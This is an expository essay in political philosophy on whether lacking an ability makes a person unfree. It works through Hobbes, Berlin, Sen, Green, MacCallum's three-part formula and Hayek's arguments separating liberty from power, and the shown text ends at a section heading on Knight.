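# Is Lacking an Ability a Lack of Freedom? The Dispute over Liberty and Capacity

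## What the dispute is about and the words it uses

The dispute over liberty and capacity in political philosophy is about whether a person who is unable to do something is, for that reason alone, unfree to do it. Writers in a tradition from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to Isaiah Berlin in the twentieth say no. They define liberty as the absence of obstacles, usually ones that other people impose, so someone whom nobody obstructs can lack strength, health or money and still be free. Their opponents, including the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green and the economist Amartya Sen, argue that a freedom a person cannot use is hardly a freedom, so illness, poverty and impairment make people less free.

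"Liberty" and "freedom" mean the same thing in nearly all of this literature. Berlin used them as synonyms. The historian Quentin Skinner notes in *A Third Concept of Liberty* (2002) that Berlin first dictated the title of his best-known lecture as "Two Concepts of Freedom", then corrected "Freedom" to "Liberty". Ian Carter and Ilkin Huseynli point out in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) that a few philosophers have tried to separate the words, without much success, and that French and German have only one word each (*liberté*, *Freiheit*).

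The question of free will is whether a person's choices are really up to her if earlier causes fixed them. The dispute about liberty is a separate one, about what prevents a person from acting on her choices, whatever caused them. Hobbes thought both that causes determine the will like everything else and that a man is free when he can carry out what he has willed, as David Nicholls (1962) explains in *Positive Liberty, 1880–1914*. So even a strict determinist can ask whether a prisoner is free to leave.

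### Five ways to be stuck in a house

Suppose that a woman wants to leave her house and cannot. Five different things might have happened:

- (a) A neighbour locked the door from the outside.
- (b) A snowdrift blocks the door.
- (c) She is too ill to get up.
- (d) She locked the door from the inside and destroyed the key.
- (e) A snowdrift blocks the door, and a neighbour who could easily clear it leaves it there.

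She is unable to leave in all five. In which of them is she *unfree* to leave?

Almost everybody says that the woman is unfree in (a). Most defenders of the Hobbes-to-Berlin line say that she is not unfree in (b), (c) or (d), because they think of freedom as a relation between people and count only obstacles that result from somebody else's conduct. They call her condition in those three cases a *mere inability* and keep the word *unfreedom* for what the neighbour does in (a). They disagree about (e). According to Carter and Huseynli, some hold that leaving the snow alone makes no one unfree, while others think that failing to remove an easily removable obstacle can do so, especially if we can hold the neighbour responsible for it.

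Those who equate freedom with ability think the woman is unfree in all five cases, but they need not think the cases are equally bad. In a 1990 address printed in The New York Review of Books, Sen compared a person who cannot walk in the park because he is disabled with one who cannot because thugs would beat him up. On his account, both lack a freedom, but he allowed that the thugs add something especially objectionable to the second case.

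Some positions lie in between, as the snowdrift case shows. Skinner agrees with Berlin that a blind man is neither free nor unfree to read, because he has no ability to read that anyone could obstruct. But Skinner thinks it would make perfect sense to say that a blizzard had curtailed his freedom if it had kept him from reaching his own lecture. Although he calls this a quibble, it means that the snowdrift restricts freedom, as the locked door does, while the illness does not. The distinction is then between obstacles and missing abilities, and it no longer matters much whether a person put the obstacle there.

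A *constraint* is whatever a given theory counts as an obstacle that reduces freedom. Its *source* is what brought it about, and its *type* is the kind of obstacle it is. Cases (a) and (d) involve the same type of constraint, a locked door, from two sources, the neighbour and the woman herself. One source can also produce several types. The neighbour could lock the door, threaten to attack her if she came out, or manipulate her for years until she was too frightened of the street to try. In that last example the obstacle is in her mind but its source is outside, so calling a constraint "internal" or "external" is unclear unless one says whether the word refers to its type or its source. Carter and Huseynli think this ambiguity causes a good deal of the confusion in the debate.

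The word "can" is also ambiguous. Kyle Swan's 2022 survey chapter, *Liberty*, separates three things we might mean when we say that someone can do something: that she has the power, that she has permission, or that nothing and nobody is getting in her way. The law permits the woman to leave in all five cases, including the one in which her neighbour is breaking it. Permission of this kind, with or without the means to use it, is *formal freedom*, and here it does her no good. In (c) she has permission and nobody interferes, but she lacks the power to leave. The dispute is about whether that lack of power is a lack of freedom.

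One more case does not fit on the list, because the woman can leave whenever she likes. The neighbour has a key and could lock her in at any time without answering to anyone, but he never does. Philosophers in the republican tradition (named after the Roman republic), most prominently Philip Pettit, say she is still unfree, because she can go out only as long as he allows it. They define freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another person's unchecked power, even if that person never uses it. Her case is the reverse of the ill woman's, who on many views is unable to leave but not unfree.

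### Berlin's two concepts

Most of the modern debate starts from *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture that Berlin (1958), a philosopher and historian of ideas, gave at Oxford. He remarked that historians had recorded more than two hundred senses of the word "freedom", and he proposed to look at only two.

*Negative liberty* is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by other people. A person is freer when this area is wider. Berlin restricted it to things that the person "could otherwise do". Being unable to jump ten feet into the air, to read because of blindness, or to understand the darker pages of Hegel does not make someone a victim of coercion. "Mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom", he wrote, partly because he thought it confused to describe a gain in some other good as a gain in liberty. On this view, the woman with the illness and the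 woman behind the snowdrift both keep their negative liberty.

*Positive liberty* concerns a different question, "By whom am I ruled?" It comes from the wish to be one's own master, acting on one's own reasons and purposes rather than being pushed by outside forces. Carter and Huseynli illustrate it with a driver who turns left and then right through an empty town. No one is stopping her from going any way she likes, so her negative liberty is complete. But she is turning because she is desperate for cigarettes, and the detour will make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about much more. She is not free in the positive sense, because a craving she would rather not have controls where she goes.

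Berlin distrusted this second idea because of how people had used it. If I have a higher self that keeps appointments and a lower self that smokes, then somebody else may claim to know what my higher self wants, force me to do it, and tell me that he has set me free. He thought that the dictatorships of his century had done this on a very large scale. In a 1962 television interview, which the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page reproduces, he put it more plainly, saying that if freedom means that the source of control lies in me, or in my nation, or in my Church, then the amount of control matters comparatively little.

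Berlin pointed out that the two can vary separately. A liberal-minded despot may give his subjects wide freedom to do as they please but no say in government, while a democracy may leave its citizens very little such freedom.

### How ability came to be called positive liberty

Neither of Berlin's concepts of liberty is the ability to do things. The ill woman may have her desires in perfect order and still be unable to reach the door. The smoker lacks self-mastery even though she has a working car and an open road to the station. One might say that she cannot help turning the wheel, which makes self-mastery look like a special inward ability, and this is probably one reason why people confuse self-mastery with ability. Berlin also discussed the sage who escapes frustration by giving up whatever desires the world will not satisfy. A woman behind a locked door who trained herself out of wanting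 to leave would be free by the sage's standard, but no more able to get out than before.

Still, many writers, including Sen, use "positive freedom" for freedom as ability. In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to economists, Sen (1987) explained positive freedom as what a person can choose to do or achieve, and referred to Berlin for the contrast with negative freedom. In the 1990 address he conceded that his version was a little different from Berlin's, but the difference is larger than that. In Sen's version, anyone who takes away my negative freedom to do something also takes away my positive freedom to do it, because I can't do what others have stopped me from doing. But I can lose the positive freedom and keep the negative one, as the example of the disabled walker shows. In Berlin's version, I can lose either freedom without losing the other.

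Carter and Huseynli are right that the ability theorists' use of "positive liberty" is somewhat confusing, but this doesn't mean that Sen and the others simply misread Berlin, since the usage is older than his lecture. Nicholls found it in an 1879 essay, which argues that someone in Shropshire who cannot spare the time and money for a trip to London is not free to make it, and that "every limitation of power is an abridgement of positive liberty". Nicholls complained that Berlin had failed to distinguish this sense of the phrase and had confused it with negative liberty.

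Green had already combined the two ideas in his 1881 lecture *Liberal Legislation and Freedom of Contract*, where he described true freedom, in its ideal form, as "the maximum of power" for everyone in society to make "the best of themselves". A reader who focuses on "power" will understand freedom as ability, but Berlin focused on "the best of themselves" and asked who was to decide what that was, and which self was meant.

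Berlin's own wording made positive freedom easy to confuse with ability. He described it as "not freedom from, but freedom to", and "free to" sounds much like "able to". The editorial note introducing one teaching reprint of his lecture goes further, saying that positive freedom is about whether you can go through the open doors, and also about whether you are master of your life. Skinner counts several false starts in the lecture, where positive liberty is first the freedom to follow a certain form of life, then being one's own master, then mastering one's inner obstacles. He argues that only Berlin's final version, freedom as the full realisation of one's self, is a separate concept from negative liberty.

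Some ability theorists regard theirs as a negative view of liberty. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defines freedom as the absence of anything that restricts what a person might want to do, including inner incapacity. Swan observes that one could equally define this freedom as having the capacity to do what one wants. It is clearer to keep "positive liberty" for self-mastery and to call the other view *freedom as ability*. Sen uses the term *capability* for what a person is able to do and be, meaning the whole set of alternative ways of living from which she can choose.

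### What hangs on the word

The American economist Frank Knight, whom Sen quotes, thought it "a clear misuse of words" to say that a citizen who cannot afford something has lost freedom, and preferred to say that he has lost power. Knight also said, however, that the freedom to do something is meaningless to someone without the means to do it. Sen replied that, in that case, the label might not matter, so long as "power" received all the importance that he would give to positive freedom. But he also suggested that much of the appeal of the word "freedom" comes from the belief that it describes what people can actually do, and that it is not quite fair to define the word narrowly and still rely on the appeal of its broad sense.

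The definition of freedom matters in politics because many people hold that protecting freedom is the first task of the state. On that view, what the state owes people depends on what counts as a lack of freedom. If only obstacles like the neighbour's lock count, the state owes the woman police and courts. She may also have some claim to a snowplough or a doctor, but it must rest on another value, such as welfare or fairness, and will have lower priority. If inability counts too, she can claim the plough and the doctor on the same grounds as the police.

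Green drew this inference openly. He argued that working in an unventilated factory damages people's health and so reduces their power to make the best of themselves, and that lacking elementary schooling cripples a person in modern society as badly as losing a limb. He therefore defended factory laws and compulsory education as measures for freedom, although they interfere with freedom of contract. The individualist writer Bruce Smith, whom Nicholls quotes, objected in 1887 that this confused two things. True liberalism, he wrote, gives every man the liberty to do whatever his fellow citizens are allowed to do, whereas socialism wants the state to provide the means too. Later opponents of poverty relief have argued similarly.

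Both arguments rely heavily on the premise that freedom comes first, and that premise is open to doubt. Berlin held that liberty is one goal among several and that people may rightly give up some of it for justice. If he is right, the ill woman can have a strong claim to a doctor because she is ill, whether or not she is unfree. The definition of freedom matters most to people who rank liberty above everything else and to those who argue with them.

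The flexibility of the word "freedom" also tempts people to define it to suit their politics. Gerald MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, thought that this flexibility, together with the high value everyone puts on freedom, had suited polemicists, though he also blamed honest confusion. Swan warns that philosophers tend to start from their political conclusions and pick the conception of liberty that supports them. His example is aimed at libertarians, who hold that freedom is the absence of coercive interference. A landowner shouts "get off my lawn or I'll call the police". That looks like coercion, but many libertarians will say that it takes away no one's liberty, since the owner has a right to the lawn and the trespasser does not. Swan suspects that a theory of property rights settles such an argument before liberty is considered. Those who equate freedom with ability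 similarly suspect that the distinction between being unfree and being merely unable may reflect an ideological bias, because it implies that what nature does to people is less important than what other people do to them.

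## Freedom as a relation between a person, an obstacle and an action

Both suspicions rest on the thought that the two sides mean different things by "freedom". MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argued that they do not. In his view there is one concept of freedom, and it always relates three things:

*x* is free from *y* to do or become *z*.

Here *x* is an agent, usually a person. The variable *y* is whatever might prevent her, which MacCallum calls a "preventing condition" and most later writers call a constraint, and *z* is something she might do or a state she might reach.

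If MacCallum is right, every claim about freedom includes both a "freedom from" and a "freedom to", although people often use these phrases to explain Berlin's distinction. The political philosopher John Charvet calls that explanation worthless. He points out that if I want to be free from other people's interference, there must be something I want to do that they are interfering with.

People seldom mention all three parts. MacCallum claims that we understand a statement about someone's freedom only when we can supply the missing part from the context.

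### Finding the hidden term

The sentence "Smith is free to leave the country" identifies a person and an action, but not what he is free from. Most listeners will think of legal restrictions. MacCallum lists other possible obstacles, such as a promise to stay, his job, or a lack of money for his passage, and asks why Smith might lack the money. We can't tell whether the sentence is true until we know which obstacles the speaker meant.

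The phrase "free beer" leaves out the agent, since beer is not one. It means that people are free to drink the beer without the usual obstacle of having to pay.

"Freedom from hunger", a phrase that MacCallum associates with Franklin Roosevelt's speeches, is harder to analyze because it names neither the action nor the obstacles. On MacCallum's reading, the action is getting enough food, and the obstacles are various "agricultural, economic, and political conditions". He does not ask whether any person caused these conditions. If the phrase meant simply being without hunger, as the sky may be free of clouds, it would not be about anybody's freedom. Roosevelt also did not want to deny hunger to people who seek it, such as a dieter who welcomes it as a sign that he is losing weight, or a political prisoner on hunger strike. He wanted a world in which nobody goes hungry despite trying not to.

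Felix Oppenheim, a political scientist, had already proposed a version of the three-part structure in the 1950s and early 1960s. In *Interpersonal Freedom and Freedom of Action*, he complained that everyone uses the word "freedom" for whatever they value, from obedience to law to economic abundance, and he looked for emotionally neutral meanings that social scientists could test. His social freedom is a relation between two people and an action. For instance, the woman behind the locked door is unfree to leave with respect to her neighbour. But since another person must always fill the middle place, nobody can even state in these terms that an illness makes her unfree. MacCallum thought that Oppenheim had limited the variables so sharply that he cut himself off from many of the real issues. MacCallum kept the structure but left open what may go into each place.

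### How the two camps differ

Negative and positive theorists can be described as disagreeing about what counts as the person, the obstacle and the action, as Carter and Huseynli explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Negative theorists take the person to be an ordinary human being with all her beliefs and desires. Positive theorists sometimes count only her rational or moral part, and sometimes treat something larger, such as her nation, as part of who she is. Negative theorists tend to count only external obstacles, while positive theorists also count fears, ignorance and cravings. Negative theorists include any action she might want to take, but positive theorists tend to include only actions that are rational, virtuous or truly her own.

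The driver who is desperate for cigarettes is therefore free to go wherever she likes, since no roadblocks stop her, while her better self is not free to keep her appointment, because her craving prevents it. Both statements can be true at once. MacCallum compares this to saying that an apple is to the left of an orange, and then that the apple's seeds are to the left of the orange's seeds. The objects are different, but "to the left of" means the same thing in both statements.

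He also doubted that one could sort the major writers into two camps. Berlin listed John Locke among the supporters of negative liberty, but Locke defined liberty as a *power* to act or not as one wills, which sounds like freedom as ability. Locke also denied that a law confines us if it only fences us off from "bogs and precipices", which sounds like positive liberty.

The dispute over ability is a disagreement about what can count as *y*, the obstacle. Berlin and Sen could agree that the woman who is too ill to get up is an ordinary person, that the action in question is leaving the house, and that the law, her neighbour and the weather do not prevent her from leaving. They would disagree about whether an illness can be an obstacle to her freedom.

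MacCallum anticipated this disagreement and suggested a reason for the wide view. Someone who wants to know how policy can reduce human misery may care whether people can remove an obstacle, and at what cost, but think it irrelevant whether other people created it. MacCallum thought this was not inherently unreasonable and said the arguments needed a closer look, but he did not pursue them.

MacCallum shows the weakness of arguing that an illness cannot be an obstacle because it is only a lack of strength, whereas an obstacle has to be present. If a man is in locked chains and nobody is guarding him, we can say that he is unfree because the chains are there or because he has no key. Similarly, we can say that a man who fails to qualify for a job lacks training, or that an educational system kept him from getting it. If so many lacks can also be described as the presence of an obstacle, those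 who exclude illness need some other reason, which has to concern either where the obstacle came from or what it is like.

### Source and type

These two features vary independently. Suppose that a woman cannot drive to the next town. Here are four possible explanations:

| | Nobody brought it about | Another person brought it about |
|---|---|---|
| **Obstacle in the world** | A landslide blocks the road | Strikers block the road |
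| **Obstacle in her mind** | She was born with a phobia of roads | Someone brainwashed her into a terror of roads |

The columns show the source of the constraint and the rows show its type. The road example comes from *Bivalent Social Freedom* (Huseynli 2023), a doctoral dissertation that defends the distinction between unfreedom and mere inability. The two phobias are adapted from the encyclopedia entry. A theorist who counts only constraints that other people bring about will say the woman is unfree in both cases on the right, including the brainwashing. A theorist who counts only physical barriers will say she is unfree in both cases at the top, including the landslide. A theorist who accepts both restrictions will count only the strikers. An ability theorist who accepts neither will count all four cases, provided he agrees that a phobia makes a person unable to drive.

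Theories of freedom also differ on whether the type of obstacle that limits freedom must make an action impossible or need only make it more burdensome. Two libertarians, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Hillel Steiner, combine wide and narrow views in opposite ways. Hayek is narrow about sources. He defines freedom as the absence of coercion by another person's arbitrary will, so he counts only obstacles that people impose intentionally, not the effects of impersonal market forces. Steiner counts obstacles created by any action of another person, whether or not that person intended the result, because he thinks any narrower limit would be arbitrary. But he is much narrower than Hayek about types, since he thinks a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else has made it physically impossible.

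Steiner and Hayek therefore each find unfreedom where the other does not. Suppose a watchman locks up a warehouse without knowing that a worker is still inside. Steiner would say that the worker is unfree to leave. Hayek would disagree, because nobody meant to confine him. Now suppose a robber says "Your money or your life!" Hayek counts this as coercion. Steiner replies that the victim can still refuse, even though refusing is dangerous. She would lose a great many freedoms if the robber shot her, but the threat alone takes none away. Steiner's reason is that a threat works only through what the victim wants. If the definition of freedom depended on desires, a person might become freer just by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be free.

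Most laws work by threatening punishment, and Steiner's view has the awkward consequence that a law against theft does not make anyone unfree to steal. Carter's solution, which Carter and Huseynli describe, is to count combinations of actions. I may be free to steal a coat today and free to spend next month at the seaside, but if the police are effective I am not free to do both. The law reduces my overall freedom without removing my freedom to do any single thing.

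An ability theorist places no restriction on the source of an obstacle, but he need not count every type of obstacle. The robber's victim is *able* to keep her money and be shot. So if freedom is simply ability, the ability theorist seems to agree with Steiner about the robber while disagreeing with him about the landslide.

The phobias raise a similar problem. Huseynli complains that ability theorists rarely define ability, although their theory depends on it. On the simplest definition, people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. Huseynli uses Keith Lehrer's example of a woman with a pathological aversion to red candy. She would take a red piece if she chose to, but she cannot bring herself to choose one. By the simple definition, she is able to take it. The woman with the phobia of roads may be able to drive in the same sense. If so, a theory meant to count every inability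 as a lack of freedom would not count hers. An ability theorist who thinks that phobias make people unfree needs a better account of ability, or a second test alongside it.

### Berlin's man in chains

Berlin answered MacCallum in the introduction to his *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). A man struggling against his chains, he wrote, need not aim at any definite further state. He may have no idea how he will use his freedom, and "just wants to remove the yoke". The same is true of classes and nations. If so, there can be freedom from an obstacle (*y*) without any action (*z*). The Open University's introductory course *Two concepts of freedom* accepts this as a refutation, on the grounds that one counterexample is enough to defeat a general claim.

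Berlin's chained man is not a good counterexample to MacCallum's formula. Berlin is right that the man may have no plans, but MacCallum never said that he must have any. The formula requires only that the chains stop him from doing some things, such as walking, stretching or lying on his side. If they did not stop him from doing anything, it is hard to see what he would be struggling against. Skinner, who otherwise sides with Berlin here, told a lecture audience that if he assured them nobody would stop them from leaving, he could equally well say that they were free to leave, and this would be true even of those who meant to stay.

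Berlin should have found this easy to accept. *Berlin on Liberty* (Ricciardi) recounts that his 1958 text defined liberty as not being prevented from doing what one wants. Berlin corrected this definition after a critic pointed out that it would make a contented slave free, and in the same 1969 introduction he explained why freedom cannot depend on a person's desires. If it cannot, then a person's lack of a definite desire cannot show that the relation lacks an action.

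Nations are a harder case, because a people may want to be rid of a foreign governor even if a local tyrant would leave each of them less room to act. MacCallum discussed this case in 1967 and thought the interesting question was who counts as *x*, the agent. If there are good reasons to regard rule by one's own people as a kind of self-rule, then the nation has become freer, because it is now free from the governor to run its own affairs.

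Skinner thinks that Berlin missed a better objection to the three-part structure. Green wrote that real freedom is the state in which a man "shall have realised his ideal of himself". A person in that state has already become his ideal, so he is not free *to* become it. Charles Taylor called this an exercise concept of freedom, as opposed to an opportunity concept, and *Reclaiming two concepts of liberty* (2013) argues that the three-part structure has no room for it. According to Carter and Huseynli, Eric Nelson replies that Green was thinking of the absence of every constraint. If I have all the means to do something, want to do it, and have no contrary desire, then I do it. Being wholly unconstrained would then be the same as doing the thing.

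This rescues the formula but has a strange result for ordinary actions. If every contrary desire counts as a constraint, a woman who is happily reading at home is not free to go out, because she would rather read. The result is less strange for Green, who was interested in one very special achievement. The dispute over ability does not depend on who wins this exchange. Sen and Berlin both want to know which options are open to a person, whether or not she takes them, and MacCallum's structure fits that question well. Ricciardi concludes that the formula is useful but hides the contrast Berlin cared about. That contrast concerns self-mastery and is different from the one between liberty and power.

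### Does the formula settle anything?

Treating freedom as a relation between a person, an obstacle and an action rules out some bad arguments. Ability theorists cannot win by saying that they defend "freedom to" while their opponents care only about "freedom from", because all freedom is freedom to do something. Nor can their opponents win just by defining freedom as the absence of constraints, because ability theorists accept that definition and count illness as a constraint.

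One might hope that if we always specified the person, the obstacle and the action, there would be nothing left to argue about. MacCallum gives the example of a man who is free from legal restrictions on raising a family but could not raise one because of social or economic arrangements. Simply calling him "free to raise a family" invites misunderstanding. Saying what he is free from removes the misunderstanding, and both sides can agree on the description.

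But the formula itself arguably favours one side. Huseynli, following the political theorist Peter Morriss, observes that ability relates only a person and an action. "She is unable to climb Mount Everest" could be true whether she has a fear of heights, has no legs or is being held back by someone. Freedom also involves an obstacle, and there must be some point in including it. If every inability is an unfreedom, mentioning the obstacle adds nothing and we could simply speak of ability. Huseynli concludes that we should use "unfreedom" only for inabilities that other people bring about.

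The first half of this argument is sound. If the obstacle has its own place in the formula, naming it should tell us something. But naming it can be informative even when no person is responsible for it. If Smith cannot leave the country, it helps to know whether the law, an illness or the price of a ticket is stopping him, because each has a different remedy. MacCallum attributed this interest to people who care about policy, and it gives an ability theorist a reason to name obstacles without sorting them by source. The ability theorist could also accept Huseynli's premise and drop the obstacle's place, which would mean giving up MacCallum's formula but would not be inconsistent. According to Carter and Huseynli, many of the social choice theorists who try to measure freedom, working between economics and philosophy, seem to treat it as a relation between two things only.

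So the formula shows that the two sides disagree about what may stand in the place of *y*, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. For that, we have to ask why anyone would single out some obstacles and not others. Huseynli's answer does not come from the formula. He became interested in the subject at the trials of a friend accused of drug trafficking, who sat in a cage a few metres away. He felt that it would have been wrong in some way to prevent them from shaking hands even if his friend had been guilty. An ability theorist can agree, as Sen did about the thugs in the park, that being kept apart by guards is bad in a special way, and still say that a friend too ill to raise his hand would also have been unfree to shake hands.

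## Why classical liberals separate liberty from power

The best-known reason for not counting illness as an obstacle to liberty comes from Hobbes (1651). In Chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Liberty of Subjects", he defines liberty as the absence of opposition, by which he means "external impediments of motion". Water held in by banks lacks the liberty to spread, and a penned animal lacks the liberty to leave. But when the impediment is "in the constitution of the thing itself", as with a stone that lies still or a man kept in bed by sickness, Hobbes writes that we say it lacks the power to move, not the liberty.

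For Hobbes, only external impediments take away liberty, whether or not a person put them there. So the snowdrift takes away the woman's liberty to leave her house just as the neighbour's lock does, but the illness does not. Berlin asks instead whether other people are interfering, a difference Swan points out. Both would say the sick woman keeps her liberty, but for different reasons, and they might disagree if the neighbour had poisoned her. Berlin could say that another person had prevented her from doing what she could otherwise do. Hobbes would have to say that the impediment was now in her own constitution, so she had lost power and not liberty.

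Hobbes was not a liberal, and he used his definition to argue against demands for liberty. He thought that people who act out of fear still act freely. A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does so freely, and a debtor who pays for fear of prison was at liberty not to pay. Since laws work mostly through fear, subjects under even the strictest ruler still have their liberty in the proper sense, and Hobbes found it absurd that they demanded it. The city of Lucca had the word *Libertas* on its turrets, but he denied that a man there had more liberty than a man in Constantinople.

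Later liberals kept the distinction between liberty and power but wanted governments to leave people alone. They have defended the distinction with four arguments, which concern ordinary speech, trade-offs, political danger and what kind of thing freedom is.

### What people would ordinarily say

Berlin appealed to ordinary speech, in which he thought it would be eccentric to call people enslaved or coerced because they are blind or cannot jump ten feet. He credited the point to the French philosopher Helvétius, who wrote that a free man is one who is not in irons, in gaol or in terror of punishment, and that it is no lack of freedom "not to fly like an eagle or swim like a whale". Hayek (1960), in *The Constitution of Liberty*, asks us to imagine a climber who falls into a crevasse and cannot get out. He expects most people to feel that the climber is "unfree" only in a figurative sense.

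Some classical liberals argue that inability is not unfreedom, because competent speakers would not call people unfree merely for lacking an ability, and a definition of a common word should fit what competent speakers would say.

Berlin's examples do not quite support the first premise. He is right that it would be odd to call the blind man coerced, but hardly anyone does. To conclude that the blind man is not unfree, we must assume that only coercion makes people unfree, which is the point in dispute. Some of the examples are also too easy. No human can fly like an eagle, and we seldom remark on lacking an ability that nobody has. It sounds much less odd for a patient who has spent a year in bed to say that she is finally free to go out.

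Hayek's example of the climber is no more convincing. In a note to it, he quotes Knight, the economist whose complaint about the misuse of "freedom" Sen discussed. Knight thought that if Robinson Crusoe fell into a pit, it would certainly be correct to speak of him freeing himself or regaining his liberty. Hayek concedes that this may now be established usage and replies only that it refers to a different conception of liberty. If so, usage supports both conceptions.

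The philosopher Jason Brennan, a libertarian who accepts a power sense of "liberty", presses this objection in *Ideologically Motivated Linguistic Revisionism*, a 2013 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. English speakers have long used "liberty" for more than negative liberty, as Berlin himself recognised, so anyone who wants to restrict the word needs a good justification. Hayek also argues that his sense is the original one. He says that Europeans entered history divided into the free, who could act on their own plans, and the unfree, who were subject to somebody else's will. Even if this is right, words often acquire new meanings without anybody making a mistake. Hayek suggests that "freedom" came to mean the absence of anything bad because English has no general adjective for the absence of something unwanted except "free of", as in a house free of vermin.

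The appeal to usage therefore shows that the sick woman is not unfree in one legitimate sense of the word, but it can't show that this is the only legitimate sense. Hayek seems to have partly seen this, because he begins by saying that asking what the words really mean would not be very useful.

### Paying for one good with another

Berlin's argument about trade-offs does not depend on how people use the word "freedom". He discusses the saying that freedom for an Oxford don is very different from freedom for an Egyptian peasant. He calls it "political claptrap", although he accepts much of the thought behind it. He agrees that offering political rights to people who are half naked, illiterate, underfed and diseased mocks their condition, and that the peasant needs clothes or medicine before he needs personal liberty. But Berlin holds that the liberty the peasant needs is the same liberty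 that professors and millionaires have, and that the peasant lacks the conditions for using it.

Suppose a government takes some liberty from the don to pay for the peasant's doctor. Berlin may well approve, since he says he would rightly feel guilty if he were never ready to make such a sacrifice. But he adds that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". If the don loses some liberty and no one else's individual liberty grows, there is less liberty than before, though the gain in justice or happiness may be worth it. Calling the peasant's gain "social" or "economic" freedom makes it sound as if nobody gave anything up.

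Hayek has a stricter version. He says that if we give up some individual liberty to gain power, we may get one good thing in place of another, but the two have no common element that we end up with more of. He thinks having one word for both misleads us.

This argument depends on the assumptions that good things conflict, that we choose better when we can see what we are giving up, and that using one name for different goods hides the loss. The first two seem right.

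Ability theorists can accept the first two, but the third is doubtful. An ability theorist can record the loss exactly as Berlin does: the don can no longer do some things he used to do, and the peasant can now get out of bed. Describing both as changes in freedom does not cancel the don's loss, because they are different people's freedoms to do different things. The American economist John Maurice Clark wrote in 1940 that when restrictions and powers are both increasing, the sum of what we are in effect free to do may be increasing too (quoted in Sato 2014, *Hayek and Knight on the Conditions of Liberal Society*). Clark acknowledges the restrictions but thinks the gains may be larger.

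To say so, Clark needs some way of adding up freedoms of different kinds, and Berlin and Hayek could object that there isn't one. But Berlin's own account of how to estimate liberty makes this objection awkward for him. In a long footnote, he writes that the extent of my negative liberty seems to depend on:

- how many possibilities are open to me
- how easy or difficult each of them is to actualise
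- how important they are in my plan of life
- how far deliberate human acts open or close them
- how much my society values them

Isaiah Berlin denies that anyone can measure degrees of freedom precisely, or perhaps put them on one scale, but he thinks we can still say that the average subject of the King of Sweden is a good deal freer than the average citizen of Rumania.

How difficult something is for me depends partly on my health, schooling and money. If difficulty affects how much liberty I have, then the doctor who makes it easier for the peasant to travel or work has given him more liberty, and the don's sacrifice of liberty has produced some liberty too. Berlin might reply that he meant only difficulties that other people create, but he lists deliberate human acts as a separate item, which would be strange if they were the only source of difficulty that counted.

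### Liberty taken away in its own name

Hayek's main worry is political. He warns against confusing the absence of coercion with taking part in government, with self-control and, above all, with the power to satisfy our wishes. He thinks the last confusion the most dangerous, for roughly this reason:

1. People will make great sacrifices for whatever they call liberty.
2. If liberty is power, then anyone who increases people's power increases their liberty.
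3. Governments can increase the power of a whole society over its circumstances by directing what individuals do.
4. So a government can take away individuals' liberty and tell them that they are now freer.

Hayek believed that totalitarian states had done this. He was alarmed that American progressives such as John Dewey were teaching that liberty is power, and he described how the definition of liberty can shift in that direction. It starts as the absence of coercion and becomes the absence of restraint, which still suggests a person doing the restraining. Then it becomes the absence of obstacles to our desires, or of "external impediment", which Hayek says is equivalent to the power to do whatever we want. Hobbes, who used nearly the same phrase, would have objected, since he used the idea of external impediments to distinguish the sick man's lack of power from a lack of liberty.

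Hayek compares a courtier with a peasant to show that liberty and power are different. The courtier lives in luxury but must obey his prince, and he may be much less free than the poor peasant. Hayek also considers a penniless vagabond who lives from day to day freer than a conscripted soldier, who has security and relative comfort. He accepts that being free may mean being free to starve.

These examples work well against anyone who equates freedom with wealth or rank, but less well against the view that freedom is ability. Hayek explains that the courtier is "less able to live his own life" than the peasant, which is how an ability theorist would put it. On that view, the courtier can do many pleasant things but can't do something more important. Republicans can also use the example, since the courtier's trouble is that he lives under the prince's power. Swan notes that Hayek is a surprising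 ally of Pettit's view here.

A more basic weakness of the political argument is that rulers can abuse a correct definition, so the risk of abuse does not show that a definition is wrong. Berlin admitted that negative liberty can be abused in the same way just as easily. A ruler can say that the self nobody should interfere with is the "real" man, or the nation, and then coerce actual people while claiming not to interfere with anyone's liberty.

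Ability theorists also need not make the mistake of moving from individual to collective power. If a dictator doubles steel output and fills the prisons, the prisoners can do less than before. Sen remarks that anyone who takes away a person's negative freedom also takes away their positive freedom, so ability theorists can object to the prisons on grounds of freedom too. Hayek's argument is a better reason to distrust governments that promise to empower people in general than to reject freedom as ability.

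### Freedom as a relation between people

Hayek has another argument, which does not depend on what governments might do. He says freedom refers solely to a relation of men to other men, and only coercion by men infringes it. In his example, a climber on a difficult pitch who sees only one way to save his life is unquestionably free, though he has hardly any choice. In support, Hayek quotes the economist Ludwig von Mises, who thought it meaningless to apply the concept of freedom to conditions outside society.

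Tom Palmer, a libertarian at the Cato Institute, defended the same view in a 2010 debate in Cato Unbound, the institute's online magazine. Palmer said that freedom is an inherently social concept and that having assets or abilities is not. A woman alone on an island can be strong or weak, but nobody there can oppress her or leave her alone. If freedom depends on how others treat us and ability does not, then ability can't be a kind of freedom. Palmer thought that liberty causes wealth.

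Even Green seems to concede something here, since he admits in a passage included in Hayek's notes that using "freedom" for anything except a social and political relation between people involves a metaphor.

Hobbes would have disagreed, because he applied the word literally to water. A metaphor that speakers have used for centuries can also become an ordinary meaning, as Crusoe's pit suggests. But one can accept that freedom is a relation between people and still deny that this separates it from power. How other people can treat me depends a great deal on what each of us is able to do, and Knight centred his criticism of Hayek on this point.

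### Knight on freedom without power

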